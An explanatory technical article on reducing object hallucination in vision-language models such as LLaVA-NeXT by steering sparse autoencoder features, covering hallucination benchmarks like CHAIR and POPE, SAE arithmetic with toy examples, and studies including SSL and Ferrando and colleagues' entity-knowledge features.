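# Steering vision-language models with sparse autoencoder features to reduce hallucination

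## What is object hallucination, and what is a sparse autoencoder?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. It can caption a photograph or answer questions about one, but it sometimes mentions objects that the photograph does not contain, an error called object hallucination. Since late 2024, several groups have tried to reduce this error with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. They search the dictionary for directions linked to correct or false descriptions, then strengthen or suppress those directions while the model runs.

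### From image to text

The open model LLaVA shows the usual design. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from two existing networks: CLIP, an image encoder, and Vicuna, a chat model. The encoder divides the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. A projector then maps these vectors into the space of the language model's word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at the model's input. In the first LLaVA the projector was a single matrix $W$:

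$$H_v = W Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ is a sequence of image tokens, which the language model processes in the same way as word tokens. In the later LLaVA-1.5, the projector is a two-layer network between a 24-layer CLIP encoder and a 32-layer Vicuna (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). The encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each (*X-LLaVA*, 2024), so a photograph takes up 576 positions in the input, while a typical question might take up ten or twenty.

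Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA in two stages. They began by training only $W$ on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. GPT-4 wrote the answers in those examples from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images.

Inside the language model, every token carries a vector from layer to layer. Each layer reads that vector and adds something to it:

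$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \Delta_l$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. The update $\Delta_l$ depends on the token's own vector and, through attention, on the vectors of earlier tokens. Attention is how a word token picks up information from the image tokens. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, looked for image content in the residual stream of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA-1.5. They could identify many object classes using simple linear functions of the stream, and editing the corresponding directions changed the model's output. They also found that image and text representations are quite separate but overlap more in deeper layers.

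The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it turns the last token's final vector into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, write the choice of the next token as

$$y_t = \arg\max_y \; p_\theta(y \mid X_s, X_t, X_v, X_o^{<t})$$

where $X_s$ holds the system tokens, $X_t$ the prompt, $X_v$ the image tokens and $X_o^{<t}$ everything the model has written so far. The new token joins $X_o$ and the step repeats. One consequence matters for captions: once the word "fork" is in the text, it conditions all later words, whether or not the picture contains a fork.

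### Why a model names absent objects

The literature usually explains object hallucination in two ways. The first is language priors. Some words tend to appear together in the training text, and the model produces the expected word regardless of the picture. The second is loss of visual information. The encoder's output may already lack detail, or the language model may attend less to the image tokens as it writes.

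In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested the first explanation on the captioning models of the time. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then compared the captioning models' errors with the predictions of each. One caption described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork in the photograph. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the word model predicted fork, spoon and bowl. Captioning models that hallucinated more made errors closer to the word model's predictions.

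*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that roughly half of the objects that LLaVA and its contemporaries hallucinated in an image were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO, a large set of annotated photographs that also underlies much of the instruction data. In images with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables. These figures fit the language-prior account, but the paper gives no baseline to compare them with. Frequent objects dominate the data as a whole, so we would expect them to make up much of any list of mentioned objects, whether or not the objects were present.

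Evidence of this kind cannot rule out the visual account either. A prior influences the next word most when the visual evidence is weak, so both causes may well operate in the same sentence. Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025) name both as causes of the error in *SAVE*, which presents one of the SAE steering methods. The distinction still matters for fixing the error, because changing the language model's activations cannot restore a detail that the encoder never recorded, such as the cup being empty or the chair unoccupied.

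### Counting false objects

Rohrbach and colleagues also introduced the standard caption test, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It extracts the objects that a caption mentions, maps synonyms to 80 COCO categories ("player" becomes "person"), and checks each against the annotations of the photograph. It yields two scores:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{false objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a false object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

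Suppose a model captions three photographs as follows.

| Caption | True objects | False objects |
|---|---|---|
| A man and a dog chase a frisbee past a bench. | person, dog, frisbee, bench | none |
| A kitchen with an oven, a sink and a refrigerator. | oven, sink | refrigerator |
| A laptop, a keyboard, a mouse and a cup on a dining table. | laptop, cup, dining table | keyboard, mouse |

The captions mention twelve objects, three of them false, so CHAIR_I is 3/12, or 25%. Two of the three captions contain a false object, so CHAIR_S is 2/3, or 67%. The third caption has two errors but counts only once towards CHAIR_S.

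CHAIR does not count omissions. If the model had written "A man", "A sink" and "A laptop", both scores would be zero, the best possible. Rohrbach and colleagues chose this because captions are summaries, and nobody expects them to list everything. But it means that CHAIR alone is not enough to judge a repair, because a model can improve its score by naming fewer things. Some papers therefore also report recall, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions; *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) gives this reason. Suppose the third photograph also contains a chair, a book and a potted plant, and the three photographs hold twelve objects in all. The original captions name nine of them, a recall of 75%, compared with 25% for the three short captions.

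CHAIR also misses false objects outside its 80 categories (a lamp, for instance) and doesn't measure errors in colour or position. Its scores depend strongly on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", CHAIR_S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, though the captions also grew longer.

That instability led Li and colleagues to design POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks the model direct questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They took 500 COCO images and wrote six questions for each, half about present objects and half about absent ones. The random setting uses any absent objects, the popular setting uses the absent objects that are most frequent in the dataset, and the adversarial setting uses the absent objects that most often occur with those in the image. InstructBLIP, another model of that generation,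 scored an F1 of 89.3 in the random setting and 78.5 in the adversarial one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes").

Low F1 scores on POPE need careful interpretation because a model can reach 66.7 without using the image. If it answers "yes" to every question, its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. MultiModal-GPT scored almost exactly 66.7 in all three settings, and LLaVA, which answered "yes" to 95% to 99% of the questions, scored barely higher. Li and colleagues therefore report the share of "yes" answers next to the scores.

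POPE asks only yes/no questions about objects it names, so it cannot show which objects a model would mention unprompted. Li and colleagues checked whether models' POPE answers agree with their captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its own captions, and MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445, of which 5 appeared in its captions. This is reassuring, but both models already gave fairly balanced answers. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that yes/no results sometimes disagree with a model's detailed description. A model can also score well on POPE and still write many faulty captions. Park and colleagues measured an unmodified LLaVA-NeXT-8B at 92.7% accuracy on random POPE questions, while 34.2% of its captions contained a false object. A long caption makes many claims, and one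 false object is enough for it to be counted as faulty.

The steering studies also use two other benchmarks. MMHal-Bench, by Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions of eight types. GPT-4 rates each answer against a human-written reference, and short or evasive answers can score well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built AMBER from 1,004 newly annotated images. It also measures coverage, the share of annotated objects that a response mentions.

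Coverage can considerably change how models compare. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, 23.6% of Qwen-VL's descriptions contained a false object, against 30.7% for GPT-4V, but Qwen-VL covered only 49.4% of the objects, while GPT-4V covered 67.1%. AMBER also has its own version of CHAIR_I, so its scores are not interchangeable with the COCO ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that AMBER computes the score for each response and then averages, whereas the original pools all mentions. For the three captions above, AMBER's method gives 24.4% instead of 25%.

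Most of these numbers come from models that are now old, but object hallucination still occurs, at least in models that researchers can open up and modify. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) raised accuracy on the popular split of POPE by fine-tuning, so the model must have been answering some questions incorrectly. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still measures object hallucination with CHAIR, on detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. New work on detecting the error was appearing in October 2026, for example *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026). These results on open research models do not show how often the largest commercial systems of 2026 name absent objects.

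### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes one activation vector $x$, for instance the residual stream of one token at one layer, and passes it through a much wider layer in which nearly all entries are zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from a basic form with two steps:

$$z_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot (x - b) + c_j)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

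The first line is the encoder. For each dictionary entry $j$, it takes the dot product of the input with a learned weight vector $e_j$, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. The terms $b$ and $c_j$ are learned offsets. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the input as a weighted sum. Each dictionary entry is a feature, with an activation $z_j$ that varies with the input and a decoder direction $d_j$ that stays fixed after training.

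Training has to keep $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and most of $z$ at zero. The basic version minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the second term penalises the total size of the activations. This penalty has a side effect: it shrinks every activation, including those that the reconstruction needs. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred the TopK function, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Since $k$ fixes the number of active features, the penalty can go, and the main loss is just the reconstruction term. (Papers differ in how they write this. Park and colleagues print a TopK encoder together with a penalty on the number of active features.)

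A toy case with two dimensions, four features, $k = 1$ and all offsets at zero shows the arithmetic. Let the decoder directions be

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8), \quad d_4 = (0.8, -0.6)$$

and let the encoder use the same four vectors. For the input $x = (1, 2)$ the encoder computes the dot products 1, 2, 2.2 and −0.4. ReLU turns the last one into 0. TopK keeps only the largest, so $z = (0, 0, 2.2, 0)$, and the decoder returns

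$$\hat{x} = 2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76)$$

The reconstruction error is $x - \hat{x} = (-0.32, 0.24)$. Its squared length is 0.16, about 3% of the squared length of $x$.

With $k = 2$, these weights would reconstruct the input less accurately, because TopK would keep features 2 and 3, whose directions overlap, and the sum would overshoot to (1.32, 3.76). A real SAE learns its encoder and decoder weights jointly, so training can correct this double counting.

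Real dictionaries are far larger. Hua and colleagues use an SAE from *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024), trained on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. It has 131,072 features and $k = 256$, so at most about one feature in 500 is active for any token. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features in large dictionaries stop activating altogether during training when they took no steps to prevent it. They cut this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions and adding a loss term that reactivates inactive features.

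An SAE always leaves some reconstruction error, and even a small error can have a large effect on the model. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the original activation. Its language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. An intervention that replaces the activation with $\hat{x}$ therefore changes the model even if it edits no features.

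### Why a dictionary might separate what neurons mix

Researchers use sparse autoencoders because single neurons are hard to interpret. Many respond to several unrelated concepts. The common explanation, which Park and colleagues also adopt, is superposition, meaning that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions.

In the toy case, suppose direction $d_2$ stands for "cup" and $d_3$ for "fork". A fork raises both coordinates of $x$, while a cup raises only the second. A value of 2 in the second coordinate could therefore come from a cup of strength 2 or a fork of strength 2.5. But the two directions are distinct, so if only one of the concepts is present, the ratio between the coordinates shows which one it is. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that barely overlap. The sparsity constraint is there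 because, if each input involves only a few concepts, a method that explains $x$ with as few directions as possible may find the ones the model uses.

Gao and colleagues have some evidence that SAEs are useful, though only for text. They collected 61 yes/no classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment or language of a passage, and measured how well the best single SAE feature solved each one. The features did substantially better than single coordinates of the residual stream. For images and text together, Rajaram and colleagues describe the dictionary they trained on LLaVA-NeXT as highly interpretable.

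However, the training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active entries, whether or not the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct perfectly by storing every activation as its own entry, with no structure. Training also uses no labels showing which captions were true. To find out whether any feature is more active when a model describes an absent object, researchers have to compare activations on correct and false mentions after training.

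## How is a model changed through a dictionary feature?

Once researchers have found a feature that is more active on correct mentions than on false ones, they can add its decoder direction to the activation, clamp the feature to a chosen value inside the SAE, or ablate it, which means clamping it to zero. Papers call all three methods steering, but the differences affect how to interpret the results, because some of these edits change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the feature.

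### Adding a decoder direction

The simplest edit takes the activation $x$ of a token and moves it along the decoder direction of feature $j$:

$$x' = x + \alpha d_j$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and a negative $\alpha$ moves the activation the other way. Take the toy dictionary again, with $x = (1, 2)$, $k = 1$ and only feature 3 active, at 2.2. Suppose we want to strengthen feature 4, whose direction is $(0.8, -0.6)$, with $\alpha = 3$:

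$$x' = (1, 2) + 3 \times (0.8, -0.6) = (3.4, 0.2)$$

This formula uses neither the encoder nor the feature's activation, so every chosen token receives the same vector, whatever the image shows. The SAE contributes only the direction, and Hua and colleagues, who use this operation, treat it as ordinary activation steering. A dense steering vector, such as the difference between the average activations on correct and false mentions, is applied with the same formula. If the SAE and dense vectors have different effects at the same step size, on the same tokens and at the same layer, the difference must come from their directions.

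Addition also preserves the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. The edited activation is $\hat{x} + \varepsilon + \alpha d_j$, so the model keeps all the information it had.

Adding one feature's direction can also change other features. If we pass $(3.4, 0.2)$ through the toy encoder, feature 4 rises from −0.4 to 2.6, as intended, and feature 3 stays at 2.2 because its direction is at right angles to $d_4$. But feature 1 rises from 1 to 3.4, and feature 2 falls from 2 to 0.2. With $k = 1$, feature 1 would now be the only active one. The directions in a trained dictionary usually overlap much less than in this two-dimensional example, but some overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions.

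### Clamping a feature and replacing the activation

Clamping works inside the SAE. In the version used in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, the encoder first computes all activations. The researchers then set feature $j$ to a value $v$, apply TopK, decode the result, and hand it to the next layer in place of $x$:

$$\hat{z} = \text{TopK}(z \text{ with } z_j = v), \qquad x' = b + \sum_i \hat{z}_i d_i$$

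For the toy input, the activations before TopK are 1, 2, 2.2 and 0. Clamping feature 4 to a value of 3 makes it the largest, so TopK, which keeps one feature here, selects it and the decoder returns $3 \times (0.8, -0.6) = (2.4, -1.8)$. This removes feature 3, which was the SAE's only information about the input. At $k = 256$ far less is lost, because a newly active feature displaces only the weakest of the 256.

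If we clamp feature 4 to 2 instead, feature 3 is still larger, so TopK discards the clamped value. The decoder then returns $(1.32, 1.76)$, the same reconstruction as without the clamp. The model's output may still change, because the next layer receives this reconstruction instead of the original input, $(1, 2)$.

That is the main difficulty with replacement. The total change to the activation has two parts:

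$$x' - x = (x' - \hat{x}) + (\hat{x} - x)$$

The first bracket is the effect of editing the feature. The second is the effect of dropping the reconstruction error, which happens even when no feature is edited. In the toy case with feature 4 clamped to 3, the brackets are $(1.08, -3.56)$ and $(0.32, -0.24)$. In a real model, the second bracket may be large enough to matter, as it was in Gao and colleagues' test on GPT-4.

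A fair control is therefore to run the model on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with no feature changed. Suppose replacement with a clamped feature lowers CHAIR_S from 34% to 28%, but the unchanged reconstruction already lowers it to 29%, perhaps because the captions have become shorter or vaguer. Only one of the six points would then be due to the feature, although comparing with the untouched model would suggest that all six were. Clamping a random feature in the same way is also a useful control, provided its clamped value survives TopK, because this too discards the reconstruction error.

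The steering strength also means something different under the two operations. Park and colleagues use addition on LLaVA-1.6 but replacement on LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, and write $\alpha$ for both strengths. An $\alpha$ of 10 adds 10 times the feature's decoder direction in LLaVA-1.6, but sets the feature's activation to 10 in the other two models. Replacement with $\alpha = 10$ would therefore weaken a feature whose activation was already 12.

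### Setting a feature to zero

Ablation sets a feature to zero to test what the model would do without it. The result depends on whether we do this before or after TopK. If we set feature 3 to zero before TopK, the activations become 1, 2, 0 and 0, so TopK selects feature 2 instead and the decoder returns $(0, 2)$. If we set feature 3 to zero after TopK, no active features remain and the decoder returns $(0, 0)$.

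Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use a form that keeps the reconstruction error. They study SAEs on image encoders, and their reason for avoiding plain replacement is that errors in the reconstruction would mix with the effect of the edit. They scale the feature's activation by a factor $\gamma$, decode both the original and the edited activations, and add only the difference to $x$:

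$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\, z_j d_j$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this subtracts the feature's entire contribution. For feature 3 it gives $(1, 2) - (1.32, 1.76) = (-0.32, 0.24)$, which is the reconstruction error alone. With $\gamma = 1$ nothing changes, so the method needs no separate reconstruction control. But it cannot switch on an inactive feature, because its $z_j$ is zero.

| Edit to $x = (1, 2)$ | Result | Reconstruction error kept? |
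|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with no edit (the control) | (1.32, 1.76) | no |
| Add feature 4 with $\alpha = 3$ | (3.4, 0.2) | yes |
| Clamp feature 4 to 3 and replace | (2.4, −1.8) | no |
| Clamp feature 4 to 2 and replace | (1.32, 1.76) | no |
| Ablate feature 3 before TopK and replace | (0, 2) | no |
| Ablate feature 3 by subtraction | (−0.32, 0.24) | yes |

### Which tokens and which layer

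These formulas each apply to one token, but the input contains hundreds, so researchers must choose which to edit. An edit to an image token can influence the answer only through later tokens' attention to it in the remaining layers. An edit to the token the model has just written acts more directly, because the model computes the next word's probabilities from that token's final vector. Prompt edits can act in both ways, since the last prompt token directly determines the first word of the answer and the edited prompt can still influence all later words through attention.

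The main studies edit different tokens. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* clamps features on all tokens in its demonstrations. Hua and colleagues add one direction on the image tokens and subtract another on the generated tokens, while Park and colleagues edit the input query and leave the generated tokens unchanged. These studies also use different features and layers, so comparing their scores cannot show which tokens are best to edit.

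An SAE's encoder is trained on activations from one layer, and Park and colleagues note that it works meaningfully only there, so replacement at five layers needs five separately trained SAEs. Addition is formally less restricted. All layers share the same residual stream, so a decoder direction from layer 25 has the right number of dimensions for layer 16, and Hua and colleagues move directions in this way. Whether such a direction keeps its meaning nine layers earlier is an empirical question.

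Choosing the layer to train on also involves a trade-off. In Rajaram and colleagues' study of LLaVA-NeXT, expert raters labelled a larger share of SAE features as multimodal in later layers, so a late layer is a reasonable place to look for features that connect the picture with the words about it. But a later edit leaves fewer layers in which word tokens can attend to the edited image token, and editing an image token after the last layer would have no effect.

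The appropriate strength also depends on the layer and the token, because a fixed step changes a long vector proportionally less than a short one. Hua and colleagues therefore make the step a fixed fraction of the length of the token's activation. Park and colleagues used fixed values and found that deeper layers generally needed larger ones. When they steered too strongly, the model produced blanks or asked for more information about the image.

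### The first open dictionary for a large vision-language model

In November 2024, Kaichen Zhang, Yifei Shen, Bo Li and Ziwei Liu released their SAE for LLaVA-NeXT-8B with *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*. In 2025, Hua and colleagues described it as the only fully open SAE for a multimodal model, which helps explain why their study and part of Park and colleagues' study use it. Zhang and colleagues trained the layer-25 dictionary of $2^{17}$ features on the roughly 779,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-NeXT. They kept the examples in the same format and froze the rest of the model. Doubling the dictionary to $2^{18}$ features did not lower the loss.

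There are too many features to label by hand, so the researchers used a larger model, LLaVA-OV-72B. They ran 46,684 images through LLaVA-NeXT. For each feature, they averaged the activation over the 576 tokens of the base image and picked the five images with the highest averages. They then blacked out everything except the most active patches and asked the larger model what the visible patches had in common. A small language model shortened the answer to a label such as "train tracks".

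To check a label, the researchers used segmentation software to outline whatever it named, then compared the outline with the active patches. They measured intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The average across 5,000 features was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images, so the labels are far better than chance, though the overlap is modest. Overlap was highest for materials (0.39) and lowest for colours (0.10). Human experts accepted the labels in 75% of their judgements, and GPT-4o accepted them in 89%. In a smaller comparison of three layers, with 100 features, the overlap was 0.30 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 25 and 0.40 at layer 32.

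The steering demonstrations clamp a single feature to a high value, 50 in several of the examples. One feature is active on pictures of eating and on the written word "hungry". With this feature clamped, the model responded to a request for a story about Alice and Bob by writing about a greedy man obsessed with profit. When asked about its feelings, the model originally replied that it does not experience emotions, but it expressed happiness with a "happy" feature clamped.

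These are selected examples. In a more systematic test, the researchers showed the model a plain white image, asked what it saw, and clamped 100 object features one after another. Only 11 changed the output, so a feature with a clear label often had no visible effect. For selected cases, GPT-4o rated the relevance of the steered output at 6.36 out of 10, against 2.02 for a random selection. The researchers warn that such results depend heavily on the prompt and that other features may inhibit the effect.

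The paper also traces one hallucination. HallusionBench, a test of visual and language-driven errors, includes a map that does not show Bolivia. Asked about Bolivia and the Amazon Basin, LLaVA-NeXT nevertheless answered "yes". To find out why, the researchers took the difference between the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" just before it answers, $D = u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$, and asked how $D$ would change if they ablated feature $j$ at token $i$:

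$$I_{ij} = D_{\text{after ablation}} - D_{\text{before}}$$

A strongly negative value means that the feature was pushing the model towards "yes". Testing every combination separately would be slow: 576 image tokens with 256 active features each already require 147,456 runs. The researchers therefore used a linear approximation. For a feature whose activation goes from $z_{ij}$ to zero, it is

$$I_{ij} \approx -z_{ij} \frac{\partial D}{\partial z_{ij}}$$

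and the gradients for all features come from a single backward pass.

In the image, the ten features that contributed most to "yes" corresponded to relevant parts of the map, such as the legend and the names of countries. In the question, the word "Bolivia" contributed most. The researchers conclude that the model looked at the right parts of the map, but the wording of the question biased it towards what it had learned in training. This is plausible, since part of the real Bolivia lies in the Amazon Basin.

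Their correction acts on different features from those behind the wrong answer. They guessed that strengthening features for written text in images would shift the model's attention from the question to the map, and found two that worked. One is active on the word "Barcelona" on street signs, the other on "Los" on traffic signs. With the first clamped high, the model replied that the map does not show Bolivia in its entirety and gives too little information to decide. With the second, it replied that the map does not specifically indicate the answer, and then went on to what "is known" about Bolivia. Both replies are better than "yes", but neither states plainly that Bolivia is missing. The researchers do not report how many features they tried before finding these two.

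They also clamped a single feature on 100 HallusionBench examples. The answer improved in 9 cases, stayed the same in 89 and got worse in 2. If clamping were as likely to harm an answer as to help it, a split at least this uneven among 11 changed answers would occur about 7% of the time. The paper gives no result for the reconstruction alone, so some of the changes, including those in the Bolivia case, could come from the missing reconstruction error and not from the feature. This is weak evidence that steering reduces hallucination, and the researchers themselves call the work early-stage. The paper's more lasting contribution was the dictionary and a method for editing the model through it.

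### Do the activating images predict the effect?

A feature's label does not always describe what the feature does to the model's output. In the demonstrations, clamping a feature that is active on pictures of chairs produced a story about a chairman. A feature for keys and keychains led to a story about developing analytic software. The "Barcelona" feature changed an answer about Bolivia, which nobody would have expected from the street signs alone.

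These mismatches arise partly because the SAEs described here have separate weights for the encoder vector $e_j$, which determines when a feature is active, and the decoder direction $d_j$, which is used for steering. The effect of steering on the output also depends on how the remaining layers respond to $d_j$. The top images are evidence only about when the feature is active.

The images that activate a feature most strongly can be ambiguous evidence of what it represents. Gu and colleagues note that two features can be active on nearly the same regions of the same images and still represent different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. To make the difference visible, they change one feature in an image encoder's vectors, then use a separate decoder network to turn the edited vectors back into a picture. For one feature, the top images showed birds with pale tail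 feathers, so it could have represented the colour, the pose of the tail or flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter.

They tested the value of such pictures on 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and encoder. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, received an explanation of a feature and two similar test images, and had to pick the image on which the feature was more active. Guessing would give 50%. For bird photographs and the encoder DINOv3, the accuracy was:

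| Explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text description of the top images | 62.8% |
| Top images | 66.3% |
| Top images and edited reconstructions | 68.2% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% |

So the top images carry information, but about a third of the pairs are still wrong. Gu and colleagues added edited reconstructions to the top and low-activation images, which helped in seven of eight settings. The gain was small, though, and showing images on which the feature was inactive helped more. The test also uses the effects of an edit to predict when the feature is active, which is the opposite direction from steering.

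Gu and colleagues strengthened or weakened a single feature, decoded the result into a picture and passed that picture through the encoder again. The feature's activation moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. When they targeted features of the encoder's summary token by editing many patch features together, the figure rose to 87.0%. The picture decoder may have caused some of the failures, and the experiments use image encoders without a language model attached, so the percentages don't transfer directly to LLaVA. Still, they show that it is risky to choose a feature for steering based only on its images.

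Hua et al. and Park et al. instead choose features by comparing how often each one is active on correct and on false answers. This ties the choice to the error they want to fix, but it only measures when a feature is active. Testing whether a feature can make the model name fewer absent objects requires steering with it.

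## Can one faithful and one hallucinatory direction reduce false objects?

Hua and colleagues tested this in 2025 with SSL (Steering LVLMs via SAE Latent Directions), a method for large vision-language models (LVLMs). From the open dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, they chose a "faithful" feature, active more often on correct object mentions, and a "hallucinatory" feature, active more often on false ones. While the model describes a picture, SSL adds the faithful direction to the image tokens and subtracts the hallucinatory direction from the tokens written so far. The share of captions with a false object fell from 29.6% to 25.2%.

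### A precursor in text models

The search for these features follows a study of text-only models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated why language models sometimes generate false facts about unfamiliar people or films. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested whether Google's Gemma 2 models could give attributes of each, such as a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and excluded the rest.

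They then passed the residual stream at the last token of each name through an SAE and counted how often each feature was active. The score of feature $j$ is a difference between two frequencies:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_j^{\text{known}}$ is the fraction of prompts with known entities on which $z_j > 0$, and $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ is the corresponding fraction for prompts with unknown entities. A feature that is active on 80% of the known-entity prompts and 10% of the unknown-entity prompts scores 0.7. The score does not depend on how strongly the feature is active.

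Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for basketball players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each feature by its lowest result, so that a feature that worked for only one category would not rank highly. They also excluded features that are active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. Because famous names are easier to predict, they checked whether the features only track how predictable a token is, and found almost no correlation between feature activation and predictability on a large sample of web text.

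Steering with the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The known-entity direction only slightly reduced refusals in Gemma 2 2B and did not reduce them in Llama 3.1 8B. When refusals did fall, the model hallucinated more. For example, when asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the steered model made up an answer instead of refusing.

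The known-entity feature is active when the model has the facts, but strengthening it changes whether the model answers without supplying the facts. This matters for SSL because strengthening a feature that is active on correct object mentions could likewise make a captioning model more confident without making it more accurate. The effect on captions therefore needs its own test.

### The search for the two features

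Hua and colleagues had LLaVA-NeXT-8B caption 4,000 images from COCO. They labelled each object word in the captions as faithful or hallucinatory and recorded its residual stream vector at layer 25. They left out words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "backpack", because neither "back" nor "pack" carries the whole word's meaning. They took equal numbers of faithful and hallucinatory words from each image, which gave 1,784 vectors, and split these 9:1 into training and test sets.

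Because the set is balanced within images, every correct mention comes from a caption that also contains a false one, so a feature cannot score well just by responding to difficult pictures. But the researchers did not balance the words or their positions in the caption. If the model tends to hallucinate certain objects, or to hallucinate late in a caption, a feature for those words or for late positions would also score well.

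On the training set, they computed the same activation-frequency score as Ferrando and colleagues:

$$s_j^{\text{hall}} = f_j^{\text{hall}} - f_j^{\text{faithful}}, \qquad s_j^{\text{faithful}} = f_j^{\text{faithful}} - f_j^{\text{hall}}$$

Of the 131,072 features, feature 36992 had the highest hallucinatory score and feature 47230 had the highest faithful score. Hua and colleagues selected these two without checks like the earlier ones for generality and for activity on ordinary text.

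To see how well the features separate the two kinds of mention, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the activations and applied it to the test set. The percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 174:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Correct out of 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinatory feature | 66.67% | 116 |
| Faithful feature | 69.54% | 121 |
| Both features | 72.99% | 127 |

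Random features gave about 50% accuracy. This baseline is easy to beat because a typical feature in this dictionary is active on very few tokens, so it gives the classifier almost no information. With 174 examples, the 95% margin of error on each accuracy is about seven percentage points. The two features clearly carry information about errors, but the six extra correct answers from combining them could be due to chance.

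We can relate these accuracies to the score. Suppose a classifier calls a mention false whenever the hallucinatory feature is active. On a balanced set, its accuracy is

$$\frac{f_j^{\text{hall}} + (1 - f_j^{\text{faithful}})}{2} = \frac{1 + s_j^{\text{hall}}}{2}$$

so 66.67% would correspond to a score of 0.33. The actual classifier could also use the strength of the activation, so this is only a rough guide. It does suggest that the feature is often inactive on false mentions, or active on correct ones, or both.

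The balanced test set also makes detection look easier than it would be in practice. Only about 8% of the objects mentioned in LLaVA-NeXT's captions are false, or 80 in every 1,000 mentions. If the combined classifier is right 73% of the time on both false and correct mentions, it would flag 58 of the 80 false mentions and 248 of the 920 correct ones, so about four in five flagged mentions would be correct. SSL avoids this problem because it doesn't use the features for detection. It applies the same directions whether or not the features are active.

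### From detecting an error to preventing it

A feature can reliably indicate an error without helping to cause it. The vectors seem to come from the object words themselves, since the researchers excluded words whose pieces lack a full meaning. By the time the hallucinatory feature is active on "fork", the word is already in the caption. The feature might record that "fork" fits the picture badly, in which case suppressing it would remove a sign of the mistake without correcting it.

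Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show that a feature can detect a concept without being useful for steering the model towards it. They gave each of several thousand features in Gemma 2 an input score, which measures how closely the feature's associated words match the tokens that activate it, and an output score, which measures how much strengthening the feature raises the probability of those words. Few features scored highly on both. A layer 8 feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it moderately did not change the topic of the text, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school". Strengthening a layer 22 feature with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 produced coherent sentences about hair.

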